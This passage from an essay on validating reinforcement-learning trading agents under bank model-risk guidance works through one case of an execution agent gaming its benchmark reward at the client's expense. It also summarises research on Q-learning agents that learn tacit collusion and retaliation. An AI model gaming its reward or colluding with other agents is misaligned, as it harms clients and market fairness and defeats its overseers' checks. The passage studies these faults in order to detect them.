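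Zernikov's design deals with the shortage of histories better than the portfolio studies do. He tested 759 hedging episodes in 2022, but many covered the same 21 trading days, and a year contains only about 12 separate periods of that length. His significance tests therefore resample whole periods before resampling the options within them. He also trained the agent twice more with different random seeds, and the 2022 failure appeared both times. However, he set trading costs to zero, so the actual gains would be smaller if the agent traded more than a Black–Scholes hedge would require.

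Other researchers change the model or limit what they explain. *X Hedging* (2026) uses ensembles of decision trees instead of a neural network, although a large ensemble can also be hard to interpret. *Deep Hedging with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports performance under different market conditions instead of explaining individual trades, and calls its interpretability analysis "intentionally lightweight".

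From Zernikov's explanation, a risk manager knows to monitor whether volatility still rises when the index falls. But he worked out why the hedge failed in 2022 and 2023 after seeing the results, and when he tried switching between hedges, it did not fix the 2022 failure.

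## What bank model validation asks of a learned policy

A bank would normally have its model validators review a hedging agent like Zernikov's before using it. Validators are employees who check models that others in the bank have built. From 2011, their main reference in the United States was SR 11-7, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026, those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2.

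### What the new US guidance covers

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the full title of SR 26-2, divides validation into three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness:** whether the model's design, assumptions and data suit its purpose.
- **Outcomes analysis:** how its outputs compare with what happened, for example in a backtest.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** whether it still works as markets, products and clients change.

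The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who have the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them, and the influence to get them fixed.

For the hedging agent, Zernikov's formula and the economic reason behind it would help show conceptual soundness. The results from the nine test years are outcomes analysis, and a validator would ask about 2022 in particular. Monitoring would track the link between volatility and share prices. Effective challenge would require a reviewer who did not develop the agent and who has the authority to keep it out of use.

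Explanations are part of the assessment of conceptual soundness. According to the guidance, "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for some models than evaluating the theory behind them. Since either option is allowed, a bank could compare its agent with Black–Scholes and never explain it. The guidance also doesn't name a technique or set a minimum fidelity, so a bank could put an untested chart of Shapley values in the file, and whether it stays there would depend on the reviewer's skill.

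SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They add in a footnote that they may still act on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they test and challenge their AI. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, June 2026) cites a Reuters report that regulators were asking about banks' use of AI during routine examinations.

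### Is a trading policy "agentic"?

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and "agentic" AI as too new and fast-changing, but applies to other AI models. The footnote making this exclusion doesn't define "agentic". In reinforcement learning, any policy that observes a market and places orders belongs to an agent, but businesses usually use "agentic AI" to mean a language model that plans tasks and uses software tools. By the business definition, a small network that chooses order sizes isn't agentic, so SR 26-2 applies to it.

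SR 26-2's definition of a model causes another difficulty. It covers methods that turn data into "quantitative estimates". A DQN fits easily because it estimates the Q-value of each possible order and picks the highest. An actor network may output the order directly, without estimating anything. Two agents could then place identical orders while only one counts as a model, which can't be what the regulators wanted. Sharma (2026), in *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI*, had already questioned whether the older guidance's idea of a model could accommodate autonomous systems.

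On 4 November, the OCC (2026) partly clarified this by publishing a framework to help its examiners assess banks' AI, including AI used in market activities. (Following an executive order, the OCC calls AI "Super Intelligence".) The framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems, but one example is a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions, which the OCC says could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with drafting. If a rules-based program can count as an agent, a learned execution policy presumably can too.

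The OCC's framework bases risk on the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given the system, and how closely people supervise it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that explainability and reversibility are among the factors a bank could consider, and that monitoring may cover rare harmful events as well as average performance. These considerations are more useful for assessing a trading agent than whether it is "agentic". The framework doesn't create requirements for banks.

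A policy trained for one trading task probably falls under SR 26-2, with the November framework adding questions about the policy's authority to act, but regulators haven't confirmed this. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the April guidance, said a request for information on banks' use of AI would come "in the near future". In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), a list that runs to 2 December, doesn't include one.

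### When strict explanation rules would bar a model

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) is a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements on what regulators should do about models that nobody can fully explain. It lists five weaknesses of explanation techniques. An explanation can misrepresent the model, change drastically after a small change in the input, fail to hold for other data, or be plausible but misleading. There is also no agreed way to measure whether an explanation is correct.

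Most existing rules require explainability only implicitly. Boards must understand the models their banks use, developers must document the logic, and validators must judge whether it is sound. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that a deep network could fail a strict version of these requirements, because nobody can conclusively attribute its output to combinations of inputs. That claim is slightly too strong, because Shapley values do attribute the whole output, although the result depends on how the program fills in missing features.

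Under risk-based rules, a bank has to examine a model more closely if it is complex and its use is important, so the bank has to give the fullest explanations for the models that are hardest to explain. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call this "somewhat ironic". More scrutiny still seems reasonable for a model that is both hard to understand and able to lose a lot of money, and the requirement becomes a problem only if validators accept no evidence other than explanation.

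They suggest that regulators first require developers to justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in various scenarios. Regulators could then allow a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better". In return, the bank would test the model's stability often, monitor its outputs, improve its data controls and human oversight, and install circuit breakers that halt it in extreme conditions. For important uses, the bank would also have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

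They are more cautious about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, since an error could leave the whole bank short of money. Regulators could allow complex models for only some kinds of exposure. They could also impose a stricter output floor, which stops a bank's own model from reducing its capital requirement below a set share of what the standard method gives.

The performance test is more practical for some agents than others, depending on what they do. Suppose a bank randomly assigns each client order to either a learned execution agent or a simpler algorithm, and order costs have a standard deviation of 50 basis points (a basis point is 0.01%). To measure the difference in average cost to within one basis point, with 95% confidence, the bank needs about 19,000 orders for each, which a large bank can collect.

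A portfolio agent is much harder to judge. If its advantage over a simpler strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.3, it would take about 43 years to become statistically significant. Requiring such agents to be "unambiguously better" is therefore close to banning them. Even for the execution agent, 19,000 ordinary orders would provide very little evidence about its behaviour in a crash.

### The case for simpler models

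Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere could replace the black box, but one that doesn't is wrong for some inputs, and the user may not know which. Rudin also disputes that interpretability usually requires giving up accuracy, at least for data whose features already have a clear meaning.

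Some financial authorities also lean toward simpler models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a report in which Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, and the Global Risk Institute question whether complex models always predict better. International insurance supervisors suggest that firms consider simpler models when the risks are high or the explanation tools are too limited. They also suggest restricting complex AI to challenging and fine-tuning traditional models. Under that restriction, a bank could use a learned trading agent to find where its usual algorithm does badly, but the agent would not place orders itself.

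For selling a large block of shares, a readable policy already exists. Selling quickly pushes the price down, while selling slowly exposes the client to price movements. In 2000, Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss showed that, under simple assumptions, the best schedule leaves this many shares unsold at time t:

x(t) = X · sinh(κ(T − t)) / sinh(κT)

X is the initial number of shares, T is the deadline, and κ is larger when the price is more volatile, the client dislikes risk more, or trading quickly costs less. When κ is close to zero, the schedule sells at an even pace. When κT = 2, it sells about 68% of the shares in the first half of the period. A validator can check every decision with a calculator. A learned agent should have to beat this formula before anyone spends time explaining the agent.

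The argument for a simple model is strongest when it performs nearly as well as a complex one, which a developer can't know without trying it. But a simple rule can still be dangerous. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. According to the joint report by the US securities and futures regulators, a trader had used an algorithm to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Volume rose as other traders rapidly passed contracts back and forth, so the algorithm sold faster into a falling market. The rule was easy to understand, but a reviewer would also have needed to ask what it would do in a panic.

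### Learned agents in live markets

Banks have used reinforcement learning in live trading for years, mostly to execute orders. In 2017 the *Financial Times* reported that JPMorgan was using a system called LOXM to execute share trades in Europe. The next year, researchers at the bank wrote in *Idiosyncrasies and challenges of data driven learning in electronic trading* that they were running the second generation of a reinforcement-learning engine for placing limit orders, which are orders to trade at a stated price or better. In 2020 RBC Capital Markets launched Aiden, which uses deep reinforcement learning to execute orders. Neither bank seems to have published a test of whether explanations of its agent are accurate.

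Rules for trading algorithms depend much less on explanation than rules for models do. The EU's 2017 technical standard, RTS 6, requires firms to test algorithms away from the live market, stress-test them at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months, and validate them every year. Firms also need limits on order price and size, and a "kill" function that cancels all their open orders. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, which a developer could provide without explaining individual orders. The UK kept a version of these rules after leaving the EU. In the United States, a 2010 securities rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset limits before they reach the market, and unlike SR 26-2, this rule is binding.

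Model rules in other countries vary more. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles of May 2023 treat a lack of explainability as one factor that makes a model complex and therefore in need of closer review. In Canada, OSFI's draft guideline expected validators to make sure that a model is understandable to the people concerned; the guideline was finalised in September 2025 and takes effect in May 2027. The United Arab Emirates is stricter about models from outside suppliers. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, a bank there must not treat such a model as fit for purpose unless the bank fully understands it. The EU's AI Act places its heaviest financial requirements on credit and insurance underwriting, which *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024) identifies as the sector's "high-risk" uses under the Act.

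### A validation file for an execution agent

Suppose a client asks a bank to sell 100,000 shares by the end of the day. A learned agent sees the time left, the shares left and the current orders in the market, and decides when to place each small order and at what price. The bank wants to claim that the agent stays within its limits, doesn't manipulate prices and copes with a crash. Different evidence can support each claim:

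| Claim | Explanation | Testing | Proof | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays within limits | Unnecessary | Checks that the limits work | Yes, if order records are accurate | Yes |
| Doesn't manipulate prices | Suggests what to test | Needs a simulator in which prices react | Only for precisely defined patterns | Blocks some methods |
| Copes with a crash | Suggests what to test | Weak, because crashes are rare | Covers the agent's response, not the market's | Stops the agent but doesn't finish the sale |

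**Limits.** A short program between the agent and the exchange can reject any order above 2,000 shares. It can also stop the agent from selling too much. Let F be the shares already sold and O the shares in open orders. The program accepts an order of size q only if

F + O + q ≤ 100,000

F + O starts at 0. An accepted order can't take it above 100,000, a sale only moves shares from O to F, and a cancellation reduces O. So the agent can never sell more than 100,000 shares, whatever its network has learned. As with the shields for the highway car, this guarantee doesn't depend on understanding the policy.

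It does depend on accurate records. Suppose the agent has sold 98,000 shares and has an open order for the last 2,000, which it cancels and replaces with another of the same size. If the program subtracts the cancelled order immediately, but the exchange fills it before the cancellation arrives, the agent can sell 102,000 shares. The program has to wait for the exchange to confirm the cancellation before subtracting the order. A test with delayed messages would reveal this fault, which no explanation of the network would show.

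Spoofing is a well-known form of market manipulation in which a trader places orders to mislead others and cancels them before they are filled. An agent that is selling could place false buy orders to raise the price. The bank can prevent this by allowing the agent to place only sell orders.

A less obvious fault could come from the reward. Banks often compare an execution algorithm with the volume-weighted average price, which is the average price of all the day's trades in that share, weighted by trade size. Suppose the agent's reward is how far its own average sale price exceeds this benchmark. It sells 90,000 shares at $50.00 in the morning, when half of the day's million shares are traded. If it sells the rest of its order quietly and the price stays at $50.00, its reward is zero.

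Now suppose the agent sells the last 10,000 shares so aggressively that the average afternoon price, including its own sales, falls to $49.80. The benchmark drops to $49.90 and the agent's average to $49.98, so the agent beats the benchmark by 8 cents a share, or $8,000, but the client receives $2,000 less. Mondaq's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks and Use Cases for Agentic AI* reports that FINRA, which oversees US brokers, lists poorly designed objectives as a risk of AI agents, and this agent's objective would be a good example.

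An ordinary backtest would miss the problem, because recorded prices don't react to the agent's orders. A reward decomposition might reveal it. If the bank split the reward into the price received and the benchmark, the Q-values for the aggressive sale would show a loss on the price and a larger gain from the falling benchmark. The validator could then confirm the behaviour in a simulator where prices react to orders, and the developer could replace the benchmark with the price when the client placed the order, which the agent can't influence.

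Here the explanation would be valuable, but it wouldn't prove that the agent doesn't manipulate the market in other ways. A proof needs a precise specification, but laws against manipulation often refer to intentions or misleading signals. A verifier could show that the agent never cancels an order within a second of placing it, but not that its orders would never mislead anyone.

Suppose the bank has ten years of data containing five market crashes, and the agent handles all five well in a backtest. If the crashes are independent and typical of future ones, the validator can be 95% confident only that the agent fails in less than about 45% of crashes, because an agent that failed in 45% would still have about a 5% chance of handling all five well (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Simulated crashes provide more runs, but they are only as reliable as the assumptions about how other traders behave.

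An explanation can help the validator choose which simulations to run. If it shows that the agent sells faster when volume rises, the validator should simulate a crash like the 2010 flash crash. A network verifier could also show that, within a stated range of inputs, the agent never places a larger order because the price has fallen further. That would rule out one dangerous response, but not a crash that other traders cause.

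The bank can add a circuit breaker that halts the agent after a 5% fall. This supports the claim that the agent stops in a crash, but not that it can handle one. If the agent has sold 40,000 shares when it stops at $47.50 and the client still owns 60,000, a further 10% fall would cost the client $285,000. The bank should therefore name in the file the person who takes over, and record a drill in which that person does so.

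### Agents that learn to collude

Several agents can also produce a fault together even if each passes validation alone. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which several trading agents have private information about an asset's value and each uses Q-learning to learn how much to trade. If they all trade aggressively, the price quickly moves towards the asset's true value, leaving them little profit. The agents learned to hold back and earned more than competing traders would, without communicating or being told to cooperate.

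They did so partly by punishing aggression. Suppose two traders each earn 5 per round if both hold back and 2 if both trade aggressively. If only one is aggressive, it earns 8, a gain of 3, and the other earns 0. But if both then trade aggressively for two rounds before holding back again, the first aggressor loses 3 in each of those rounds and ends up 3 worse off overall. In the simulated market, agents couldn't see each other's orders, and an unusual price movement triggered the punishment.

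An accurate explanation of such an agent might be "it trades more after a large price move". A validator could easily approve this because it sounds like a sensible response to news. A better check is to intervene, as Atrey and colleagues did with Atari agents. The validator makes a simulated rival trade aggressively once, then watches whether the agent retaliates for a few rounds before holding back again. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues used this kind of test on Q-learning agents that set prices for goods, and found temporary punishments followed by a gradual return to high prices.

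However, Dou, Goldstein and Ji found another way for agents to earn high profits that the test would miss. When prices were very noisy, an agent that traded aggressively could lose money through bad luck, underestimate the value of that strategy and stop trying it. If all the agents learned with the same bias, they traded less aggressively as a group. There was no punishment to detect, and each agent's explanation could accurately describe what it had learned.

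In a simulator, researchers can calculate the profits competition would produce and compare them with what the agents earn, but nobody knows that benchmark for a real market. The simulations are also far simpler than real trading. Calvano's agents needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, facing the same few rivals throughout, so it is uncertain how often live agents would reach the same result.

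Validation inside a single bank is poorly suited to finding out how agents at different firms interact. Under SR 26-2, banks should consider how their own models interact, including when they share data or methods, but a validator has no access to other firms' agents. Every order could be within its limits, and competition law generally requires an agreement, but these agents never made one. A market regulator could run several firms' agents together in one simulator, but the firms would have to hand over policies they regard as trade secrets.
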